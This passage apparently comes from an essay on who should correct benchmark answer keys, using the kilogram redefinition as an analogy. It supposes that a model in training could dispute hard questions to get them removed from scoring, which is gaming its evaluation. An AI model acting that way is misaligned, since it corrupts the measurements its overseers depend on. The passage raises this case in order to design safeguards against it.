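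Someone other than the system under test should have the authority to correct the reference, because even a recorded reason can be self-serving. Governments took the final vote on redefining the kilogram, although the laboratories whose experiments disagreed also had seats on the committee that advised them. An AI company that writes the answer key for its own models is even less independent of what it tests. Handing the decision to outsiders takes time, and they may understand the subject less well. They can also be wrong, so others need a way to challenge them with evidence.

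Maintainers could reduce the delay by immediately suspending a disputed answer from scoring and replacing it only after a full check. But if they suspended an answer after every objection, a model in training could get rid of hard questions by disputing them, so they would have to limit how many are suspended at a time. The 5 µg limit on changes to the kilogram has a similar purpose, and it slows good corrections as much as bad ones. With a comparison every three years, removing an error of 35 µg, like the one staff found in 2014, would take about two decades if the committee applied the limit every time.
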